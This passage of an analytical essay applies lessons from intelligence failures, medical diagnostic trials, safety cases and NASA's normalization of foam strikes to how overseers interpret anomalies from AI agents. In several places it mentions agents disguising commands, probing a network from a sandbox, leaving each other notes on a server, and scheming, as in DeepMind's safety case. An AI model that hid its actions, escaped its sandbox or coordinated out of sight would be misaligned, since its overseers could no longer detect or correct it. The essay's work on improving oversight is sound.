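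### Iraq: no evidence of weapons, read as concealment

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program since 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the Silberman–Robb report, examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

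The analysts had earlier made the same kind of mistake as the Israelis. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that one existed and was far more advanced than expected. They concluded that Saddam Hussein's government was very good at hiding weapons, which was true at the time. Saddam then destroyed his stockpiles but kept obstructing the inspectors. By 2002 the analysts' corrected picture of Iraq was about a decade old.

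The commission blamed analysts for turning their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons into a presumption, so that they demanded proof that Iraq had none. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself. Some analysts then treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. For example, satellite images from 2001 contradicted a story made up by an informant code-named Curveball, who claimed to know about mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi concealment.

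Believing that Iraq hid its weapons can justify giving an empty search less weight, but it can't turn that search into evidence that the weapons exist. If Iraq had no weapons, a search was certain to find none, and no other hypothesis could make that result more likely. Finding nothing could therefore only lower the probability of weapons or leave it unchanged. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks they are hidden so well that each search has only a 10% chance of finding them. After ten independent searches find nothing, the analyst should still be 76% sure. Becoming more confident after each empty search would be a mistake even if Iraq did have weapons.

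Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminum tubes was the most important evidence that it had a nuclear weapons program. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts called this a "cover story". But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed anyone's view. The tubes themselves were more informative, since they had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

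The government's rocket specialists could have settled the matter, but they made it worse by judging that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets. They didn't know how precisely Iraq's own rockets, or comparable American ones, had to be made. They had spent their careers almost entirely on Soviet weapons, so their expertise, like that of the physicians who knew the old treatments best, applied to a different case.

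Errors in one area also spread to others. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons team had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons, until Curveball's fabricated reports on biological weapons pushed it back. The team reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Daily briefings also repeated reports on the same subject, which gave an impression of confirmation even when the reports all came from one source.

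The commission found no evidence that pressure from politicians had changed any judgment, and the analysts it questioned all denied that it had. But analysts did say that the approaching war influenced them. American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so the analysts leaned toward the worst case, and they didn't tell their readers they were doing so. Preparing troops for an unlikely danger is sensible, but it doesn't justify reporting the danger as likely. Similarly, an overseer who stops a run as a precaution should take care not to record that the agent was probably trying to escape.

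Better reasoning might not have produced the right answer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the analysts' conclusion was the most plausible one available, and that a better analysis would mainly have made them less certain of it. The commission largely agreed, and doubted that studying Iraqi politics would have changed the conclusion, because regional experts also assumed that Saddam would never give up his weapons. Few people would have guessed that a ruler would destroy his weapons and then act as if he still had them. Still, less certainty could have mattered a great deal to someone deciding whether to start a war.

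In all three cases, analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit a strong assumption about the opponent. They assumed too little of the opponent in Israel's case and too much in Iraq's, and misread the evidence accordingly. The Hugging Face breach could push AI companies from underestimating their agents toward overestimating them. Their overseers now know that agents sometimes disguise their commands, so they have reason to distrust a clean log. But a clean log is evidence of concealment only if agents with nothing to hide usually leave a messier one.

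### Signals and noise

Intelligence analysts usually describe these failures in terms of "signals" and "noise", a vocabulary they took from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Signals are clues that point to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) summarizes her finding that the United States had the relevant materials in 1941 but failed to pick them out from "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

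In both the Israeli and Iraqi cases, interpretation failed after the filtering had largely worked. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence had already picked out the indicators and listed them. In 2023, an analyst had matched the exercise to the plan, and on the last night officials singled out five signs and discussed them. A better filter, which people often think analysts need, would have done little for the Israelis. In the Iraqi case, agencies were arguing about the tubes in detail, and the commission concluded that the trouble was "that most analysts were thinking the same thing."

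Wohlstetter's account is subtler than the popular version. She wrote that the signals of 1941 became clear only afterward, and that plenty of evidence at the time supported the wrong interpretations. To recognize a signal, a person must already have some idea of what the attack would look like. The colonel who found the Hamas exercise "totally imaginative" was in much the same position as the engineer who ruled out action by an agent. Sorting evidence therefore involves interpreting it, even with better filters.

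Missing information did play some part. Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and did not track lower-ranking commanders, so it didn't detect thousands of people preparing overnight. Intelligence officers also withheld some intelligence from commanders to protect their sources. The military's inquiry judged that an alert would probably have followed if one authority had seen all the intelligence.

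The two Israeli failures also differed in who misread the evidence. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes Bar-Joseph as saying that in 1973 many people inside military intelligence warned of the danger and Zeira ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Letting the analysts report their own estimates might have been enough in 1973, but it would have achieved much less in 2023, when only V. and one or two others, all fairly junior, insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

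### The false alarm of spring 1973

In April 1973, an Egyptian source told Israel that war was imminent. Zeira doubted it, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took it seriously, and the army went on a costly alert. No war came. Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May than in October. After being wrong in May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right.

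Zeira's colleagues were right to give him some credit, but perhaps less than they did. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of war in May at 10% and Elazar at 60%. A quiet May was 90% likely on Zeira's view and 40% likely on Elazar's, so it should have multiplied the odds in favor of Zeira's judgment by 2.25. That is a modest increase, and it hardly justifies ignoring Elazar five months later, when the evidence was different.

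The alarm was probably not false, either. Sadat had intended to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. Zeira's prediction was correct for the wrong reason, and it strengthened his confidence in the Concept. The episode also made the next deception easier. Much of the artillery and bridging equipment that Egypt had moved up for its spring exercise stayed near the canal, and the Israelis had come to regard its presence as normal by the time later preparations began.

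Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that a correct warning can look like a mistake, because an attacker who sees the defender prepare may cancel the attack. Companies that stop suspicious training runs have the same problem, since they would see no breach whether the alarm was false or stopping the run prevented one. If they counted all such cases as false alarms, staff would trust the next warning less than they should.

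### Why Betts thinks some failures are unavoidable

Betts argues that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures. Evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or appointing a devil's advocate, create new problems while solving old ones. A service that reacts to every possible threat will raise so many false alarms that its leaders stop listening. He also thinks more of the major failures happen because of leaders' psychology than because analysts can't find the relevant data, since leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

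In one story, worried colleagues of a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 predicted war every year, and he told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was wrong about the two world wars and right in about 96% of those years, roughly as often as a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery.

Israel's experience after the surprise attack of 1973 comes close to testing Betts's claim about reforms. According to Milshtein, the attack became a founding lesson for the intelligence services and shaped instructions to analysts for generations. At ceremonies for the fiftieth anniversary, shortly before the Hamas attack, senior defense officials said that their ways of thinking had fundamentally changed. The second failure is good evidence that such lessons can't be relied on, but they may still have helped, because attacks that Israel foresaw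 and deterred in the meantime would have left little trace.

Betts's argument also doesn't excuse any particular mistake. Some failures are bound to happen, but a given one may still have been avoidable. The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* reports that Halevi himself called October 7 a preventable failure. The WMD Commission took a middle position on Iraq and wrote that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. Overseers can be held to that standard even when they can't find the right answer.

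### Inquiries begin with the ending

Like the published AI incidents, these three cases can't show how often a benign explanation is wrong, because nobody investigates the explanations that were right, such as when Egyptian exercises really were exercises. Commission members also have the benefit of hindsight. Shlaim (1976) argued in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that the Agranat Commission had separated signals from noise more cleanly than anyone could have in September 1973.

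The clues really were ambiguous. On October 4, 1973, at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know they were about to go to war, according to testimony reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. If an Israeli spy had questioned one of them, the officer would probably have said, and believed, that the preparations were an exercise.

Documents written before the outcome, such as the October 5 review, the colonel's reply and the American estimate of 2002, partly solve the problem of hindsight because they record what people thought at the time. But investigators chose these papers from a vast number after learning which ones mattered. The papers are therefore strong evidence of how these particular people reasoned, but only weak evidence of how such people usually reason.

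The same selection affects the dissenters. The lieutenant of 1973 and V. are known today because they were right, so their cases don't show that organizations should generally believe a junior person with an alarming report. Curveball's alarming report was false, and the analysts who believed it helped make the case for the Iraq War.

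## Does asking people to reconsider their explanation work?

Asking people to reconsider an explanation helps a little in some experiments and not at all in others. Most of the procedures have people review what they already know, which can correct careless reasoning but is unlikely to fix an outdated belief about what an AI agent can do. Physicians benefited more clearly from training that gave them new knowledge about similar-looking diseases. None of the trials described here involved people overseeing AI systems, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy.

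### Pausing and reflecting

The simplest procedure is a diagnostic time-out. A physician stops at a set point, such as before sending a patient home, and asks what else could be wrong. Structured reflection takes more work. The physician writes down the current diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but are missing. After doing the same for other possible diagnoses, the physician chooses again.

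*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) describes a test of structured reflection with 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated six cases, which brought certain diseases to mind. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of these resembled the earlier cases but had different causes, and the residents reconsidered those four using structured reflection. The average score, out of 4 points, rose from 1.55 to 2.03 among second-year residents and from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-year residents.

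Even after reflecting, the second-year residents earned only about half the available points. No group diagnosed the cases a second time without the method, so some of the gain may have come from the second look alone. The bias itself has also been hard to reproduce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used the same approach with 117 residents and found no significant effect of the earlier cases.

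Reviews of multiple studies suggest a modest benefit. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* covered 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals and estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38. If that figure is in standard deviations, as is usual, an average physician who reflected would do better than about 65% of those who did not. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies of tools for physicians to use on the job and estimated small improvements. But Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students, and neither improved their diagnostic accuracy.

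Teaching people to catch their own biases has worked less well. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on how to recognize and counter two biases: stopping after finding a first diagnosis, and choosing a common disease because it came easily to mind. Another 46 students had no seminar. In an exam more than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students looked for a second diagnosis in cases that had one, compared with 48% of the untrained students. In cases with an uncommon cause, 45% of each group found it.

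The exam also included cases with only one problem. In these, 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students reported a second problem that did not exist. The training therefore didn't make students invent more problems, but many people who look for another explanation will evidently find one even when none exists. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference much below 20 percentage points. It is good evidence that one seminar has no large effect, but weaker evidence that it has no effect at all.

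### Asking what does not fit

Telling people to slow down gives them more time but doesn't suggest how to use it. An engineer who blames a faulty installer could spend ten more minutes reading its settings and end up more convinced. Asking "What does not fit?" directs attention to evidence against the explanation, such as the 300 different addresses in the invented alert.

Diagnosis times suggest that most physicians' errors don't come from haste. The 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 seconds over wrong ones. Sherbino and colleagues mention similar results from a Canadian qualifying exam, where slower diagnoses were less accurate. This doesn't mean that slowing down causes errors, because people take longer over cases they find hard.

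*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of a general tool that used the mnemonic "SLOW". Medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America worked through cases written to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the tool made no difference to their accuracy.

Asking the more specific question, "what does not fit?", doesn't reliably work either. The guided reflection in the trial by Lambe and colleagues asked students to look for evidence both for and against their diagnosis, and it failed. None of these medical trials directly compared that question with "slow down", so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

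The usefulness of asking what doesn't fit an explanation also depends on what the person knows. Someone who has never seen a broken installer may not realize that 300 different addresses are odd. An engineer with an outdated picture of agents could even answer wrongly. If asked what doesn't fit the theory that the agent did it, they might say the search was too orderly for an agent. They would have followed the procedure correctly and become more confident in the wrong explanation.

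### Checklists that leave out the answer

A diagnostic checklist can give general reminders, such as "consider alternatives", or list possible causes of a particular symptom. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested both kinds with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath and could order up to 30 tests per patient.

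The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first gave only a final diagnosis. The second also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The third did the same with the help of a list of 17 possible causes, and were told that the right answer might not be on it. The list included the right answer for three of the six patients.

| What the students had | Right answer among the diagnoses they wrote down | Final diagnosis correct | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
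|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | Not applicable | 49% | 59 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Prompt and a list with the right answer | 89% | 75% | 73 |
| Prompt and a list without the right answer | 66% | 43% | 68 |

A list that contained the right answer helped a great deal. A list without it may have slightly reduced accuracy, although the drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. Students with an incomplete list were no more accurate than students with no list, but they were more confident in their diagnoses by a statistically significant margin, even though the researchers had warned them.

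Prompting students to consider alternatives had little effect on its own. In 31% of the prompted cases, the student never wrote down the right diagnosis, so ranking the listed ones could not produce it. In at least another 16%, reconsidering could have helped because the student had written down the right diagnosis, but they chose a different one.

When an AI company gives its on-call staff a list of common causes for a network alert, the list may help or mislead them. If it includes deliberate action by an agent, it could remind a tired engineer of that possibility. If it hasn't been updated since before agents could search networks, it could make the engineer more confident but no more accurate. A note at the bottom saying the list may be incomplete would probably not prevent this.

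### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure, designed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst can remove it. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. The analyst then checks how much that result depends on any one piece of evidence and notes what future evidence would change it.

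The table applies a simplified version to the invented network alert, with some extra evidence.

| Evidence | Faulty installer | Human intruder | Agent probing on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert came at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The package server still responds | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The machine tried 300 addresses once each | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
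| The logs show no login from outside | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The connections began just after the agent's commands | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Agents could not search a network methodically in last year's test | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The engineer can ignore the first two rows because they fit every explanation. The intruder theory does worst, and the installer and agent theories tie. But the only item against the agent theory is last year's test result, which is an old assumption about the agent's capabilities entered as evidence. If the engineer checks how much the ranking depends on that row by removing it, the agent theory comes first, with no evidence against it. The method gives the engineer a chance to notice the problem, but it doesn't show that the test is out of date.

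If the engineer never thinks of the agent and leaves out the last column, the installer wins by one item to two, and rechecking won't change that. Like Bayes' rule, the method only compares the explanations on the list. A column for "something else" wouldn't help much, because the engineer wouldn't know how to fill it in.

Counting inconsistencies also leaves out base rates. If faulty settings cause nearly all weekend alerts, the installer explanation should be considered more likely from the start, but the table doesn't account for this. The method could then lead to a false alarm.

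Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but there was little evidence for this. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. A randomly chosen half received half a day of training in it. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. By Bayes' rule, the best answer was a tribe called the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

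| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best-supported tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checked how their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

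Neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The trained analysts thought more carefully about which facts mattered, but they mostly ignored the base rates, and about a third reached conclusions that contradicted their own tables. Only five followed the instruction to rely solely on inconsistent evidence. The trial tested the method as people use it after a short course, so better training might improve the results. With 25 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit.

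The most encouraging result for overseers is that the trained analysts were far more likely to check their assumptions. In the network example, that step could expose the reliance on last year's test result. But the researchers supplied accurate figures, so there was no outdated belief to find. They also named all four tribes, so the trial didn't test whether the method helps people think of an explanation they have missed.

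Other experiments have been no more favorable. In one, participants analyzed a scenario adapted from the Iraq weapons case. Those who used the version of the method that the British government teaches did not show significantly less confirmation bias than those who didn't use it. The groups were small, so this experiment too could have missed a moderate benefit. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an earlier study by Lehner and Adelman, tested the method on 24 people. According to Dhami and colleagues, it reduced the bias only among people with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with.

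A statistical method did much better with the same 50 analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combined several analysts' judgments. This reduced the average error by 61%. Combining judgments works well when people make different mistakes, because many cancel out. If ten engineers all think agents are too weak to search a network, their average will contain the same mistake. A company would gain more by including someone who uses the newest models every day.

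### Imagining the opposite result

Another approach is to ask people how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in 1984. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, people who did this were less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their beliefs. The instruction worked better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The difference between the two instructions is similar to the difference between asking "what does not fit?" and saying "slow down".

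Suppose the engineer finds that the package server was slow that night and takes this as evidence that the installer was faulty. They should ask whether a fast server would have counted against that explanation. If not, the server's speed isn't evidence either way. This question addresses the mistake physicians made when they read neutral details as support for the diagnosis they already favored.

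The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Williams and Mandel in which people gave more accurate and consistent probabilities when the question named the alternative. An incident form could therefore use "How likely is it that a fault caused this, rather than something else?" instead of "How likely is it that a fault caused this?"

These techniques make people apply their own standards evenly, but they don't help when a standard is out of date. An engineer who treats an orderly search as evidence of a human, and would have treated a clumsy one as evidence of an AI agent, is being even-handed but may still be wrong.

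### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred explanation, whether or not they believe the argument. This should make it easier to object, because nobody can blame the advocate for disloyalty. But colleagues also know that the advocate has to disagree, so they may listen politely without reconsidering their explanation.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates, who were assigned to disagree, with people who really did. Sincere dissenters led groups to produce more and better solutions. A devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for a colleague with real doubts, although the groups were coming up with solutions rather than trying to explain an alert correctly.

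Israeli military intelligence created a devil's-advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, but Israel was surprised again in 2023. The red teams that reviewed the usual assumptions about Hamas that September had largely agreed with them. This one failure shows that official critics won't always disagree when it matters, but not whether they usually help, since nobody knows how many smaller mistakes they prevented.

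Sincere dissent didn't prevent the attack either. A colonel dismissed the Unit 8200 analyst's warning. Her objection was still more useful than a general challenge, because others could check her comparison of the Hamas exercise with the written plan. A critic who has read only what everyone else has read can question how colleagues interpret the reports, but can't supply what the reports leave out.

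The same applies when an AI company asks a second AI model to argue against the engineer's explanation. The model could be good at finding gaps in the explanation, but its knowledge of agents may be as out of date as the engineer's.

### Adding knowledge instead

The clearest evidence that new knowledge helps comes from a randomized experiment with 91 residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had each resident practice telling apart the diseases that cause either chronic diarrhea or jaundice, and gave feedback on the answers. They did not ask the residents to watch for bias.

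A week later, the researchers tried to plant a wrong diagnosis by showing the residents a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. The residents then diagnosed patients who appeared to have one of these diseases but had something else. Those who had not practiced on the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to give the planted diagnosis. This is stronger evidence than the Dutch finding that residents with more knowledge made fewer biased diagnoses, because here the researchers chose at random who received the extra knowledge.

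However, the training closely matched the test. The researchers knew which diseases the residents would confuse and gave them practice on exactly those. An AI company can train overseers this way for confusions it has already seen, but not for behavior that no agent has yet shown.

An overseer might practice in a similar way on unlabeled logs from faulty installers, human break-ins and recent agents, saying what caused each one and then learning the answer. The company would have to replace the agents' logs whenever a much more capable model arrived, or the exercise would train overseers to recognize agents the company no longer runs.

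New knowledge can also correct mistakes that reconsideration can't. In the example of the three alerts, an engineer who carefully redid the calculation with the outdated likelihood would get the same wrong answer. If they learned the true likelihood, they would find that the agent was the most likely cause.

Reconsidering can still lead to new knowledge if it makes someone look for more evidence. An engineer who notices that the installer theory doesn't explain the 300 addresses might open the agent's log and find the commands that caused the connections. But in the Berlin experiment, Kämmer and colleagues found that neither the prompt nor the lists significantly changed how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. The students were already ordering more than 20 of the 30 available tests per patient, which left little room for more. An engineer who has looked only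 at network records has much more left to check, so telling them to open the agent's log would probably be more useful than telling them to think again.

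## What rules can be set before an anomaly appears?

Before a run starts, overseers can write down what they think the AI system can't do, what they would see if they were wrong, and what they would then have to do. This leaves less to the judgment of a tired engineer who already has an explanation in mind. But such rules can weaken over time. NASA had a label for anomalies that did not fit expectations, and it stopped working once the same anomaly had recurred often enough without causing harm.

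### Predictions with an expiry date

The form below is a made-up example. The team running the invented agent fills it in on Friday afternoon, some hours before the network alert, and treats any test older than three months as expired.

| The agent can't... | Why we think so | What would prove us wrong | What we do then | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the network except through the package installer | Sandbox settings, checked today | Its own commands open a connection | Read the agent's log | When anyone changes the settings |
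| Search a network methodically | A test of the previous model, four months ago | It contacts more than 20 machines in a minute | Pause the run, then read the log | Already expired |
| Get out of the sandbox | An escape test of this model, one month ago | Any machine except the package server answers it | Disconnect it and call the security lead | In two months, or when the model, tools or permissions change |

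At 2 a.m. the agent's machine contacts 300 others in a minute. That contradicts the second line, so the engineer pauses the run without having to decide which explanation is right. The team might have avoided the problem, since filling in the form on Friday showed that the belief rested on an old test of a different model.

METR's growth rate is a rough guide to how long overseers should rely on an assumption about an agent's abilities. At that rate, a three-month-old estimate of its software abilities is too low by a factor of about 1.8. An expiry date is only a fallback, though, because a new model can arrive the day after a test.

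Expiry dates address the mistake of revisiting judgments too late, which organizations have admitted to making. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered its judgment about open internet access quickly enough. OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, in December 2023. By August 2026 it considered the original version obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

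The team also lists on the form which observations would count as surprising, so nobody can choose them after seeing the logs. If the team adds how likely it thinks each observation is, investigators will later have a kind of estimate that the published incident records lack.

The form's main weakness is that it covers only what the team has thought of. In early May, few people at OpenAI would have written "agents can't leave each other notes on the package server". A broader line, such as "the agent uses each service only for the purpose we gave it", would have covered the notes without anyone imagining them. The form also helps only if the engineer sees it when the alert arrives. Yaron Finkelman's own warning apparently didn't help him on the night before the Hamas attack.

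When a prediction fails, people may also correct only a minor point, crossing out "can't search a network" but leaving "can't get out." Someone other than the engineer on duty should therefore approve the revised form and check whether the remaining lines are still true. None of the experiments on reconsidering a diagnosis tested predictions of this kind, so the argument for using them is based on reasoning and past failures.

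### Defeaters in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. They also record defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn or weaken a claim if correct.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that set out an assumption about the model's capabilities and the reasons for it. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

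Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside the company. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They disputed the need for exceptional stealth, citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single harmful change that nobody was trying to hide. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, which makes it a weaker example.

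The reviewers also thought DeepMind needed stronger evidence about real use than its tests provided. The tests gave moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment.

DeepMind's testing policy assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, so would any model developed before the next scheduled test. Yet developers work on situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because these make products more useful. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case therefore wanted it to specify which observed behavior would make it invalid. DeepMind had listed several ways the case could fail and expected it to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on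 deployment. If DeepMind meant it only as research, they held it to an unusually strict standard.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to write a safety case that could be proved wrong. Their example is an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Their draft inherited DeepMind's assumption that oversight good enough for human employees would also work for an AI. They withdrew the assumption because no measurement could count against it, and wrote that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They replaced it with the testable claim that RobotCorp's code review catches at least a set share of the harmful changes testers plant, while raising few enough false alarms for staff to cope.

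That claim applies to one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product until new tests succeed. The main claim lasts three months, and RobotCorp has to keep it current throughout. An outside review that took as long as the review of DeepMind's case would finish just as the claim expired.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also provide questions for finding out whether people are explaining doubts away, such as whether the case resists or absorbs anomalies too easily, and whether its writers acknowledge each doubt where it arises but never let the doubts affect the conclusion. The decision-maker lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. They also record any unease and look for its cause. If the unease remains after the investigation, it becomes a defeater. An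 engineer who finds 300 addresses odd for an installer could then record the doubt before being able to prove anything.

RobotCorp's evidence for its code review is still "to be gathered". The researchers also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not run them. Their work shows that people can write such a case, but not that it would help them notice more warning signs.

### How foam strikes became familiar at NASA

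NASA's space shuttle program called a problem "in-family" if staff had seen it before, analyzed it and understood it, and "out-of-family" if it was new or outside the expected range. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the shuttle Columbia, reproduces both definitions. Managers could also approve a result outside the limits as in-family if it had happened before, so they could apply the label to a familiar problem that no one had solved.

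The shuttle's fuel tank had a coat of insulating foam, and pieces broke off during launch. The original design rules allowed no such debris, because parts of the heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The largest pieces often came from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near where the tank joined the shuttle.

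| Launch | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | The ramp lost a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the shuttle and closed the case without correcting the cause |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster made 707 dents and knocked off a tile | Had the crew inspect the damage in orbit, then changed the booster's material |
| June 1992 | Ramp foam came off, and the shuttle landed with the largest area of tile damage yet | One office called it an "accepted risk", another "not a flight or safety issue" |
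| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tiles | Called it "in-family" |
| November 1997 | The shuttle took 308 hits | Called it "out-of-family", tried fixes over nine flights, and eventually accepted the risk |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam damaged a booster | Ordered a study, due after the next launch |

In October 2002, photo analysts wanted NASA to record the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required solving the problem or showing that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers refused, although NASA had given that label to every earlier ramp loss it knew of. The deadline for studying the foam loss later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

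Schedule pressure probably contributed, since people have a reason not to apply a label that stops work. NASA was working toward a February 2004 launch of a space station section, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Some senior managers denied undue pressure, but the Board found the workforce's account more convincing.

At the review before the next flight, managers heard that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp foam would stay on. The Board found that the calculation left out three earlier losses and gave equal weight to the right-hand ramp, which had no known foam losses. The left ramp had lost foam on about 10% of flights. Six shuttles had landed safely after such a loss, but this was weak evidence of safety, because even if each loss had a one-in-four chance of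 destroying the shuttle, all six would still land safely about 18% of the time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People gradually accept events that are not supposed to happen. Booster seals had eroded on several earlier shuttle flights, and officials took the safe landings as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, wrote that "erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred", a passage the Columbia Board quoted.

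Foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and initially classed it as out-of-family. Under NASA's rules, the engineers who gathered to study it should have become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and a manager in charge. Nobody gave them that status, so they had a deadline but almost no guidance. Three days later, a manager wrote in a log that the debris was similar in size to the piece that had hit a booster in October. Although this piece had hit a wing instead, the comparison brought the strike close to being in-family.

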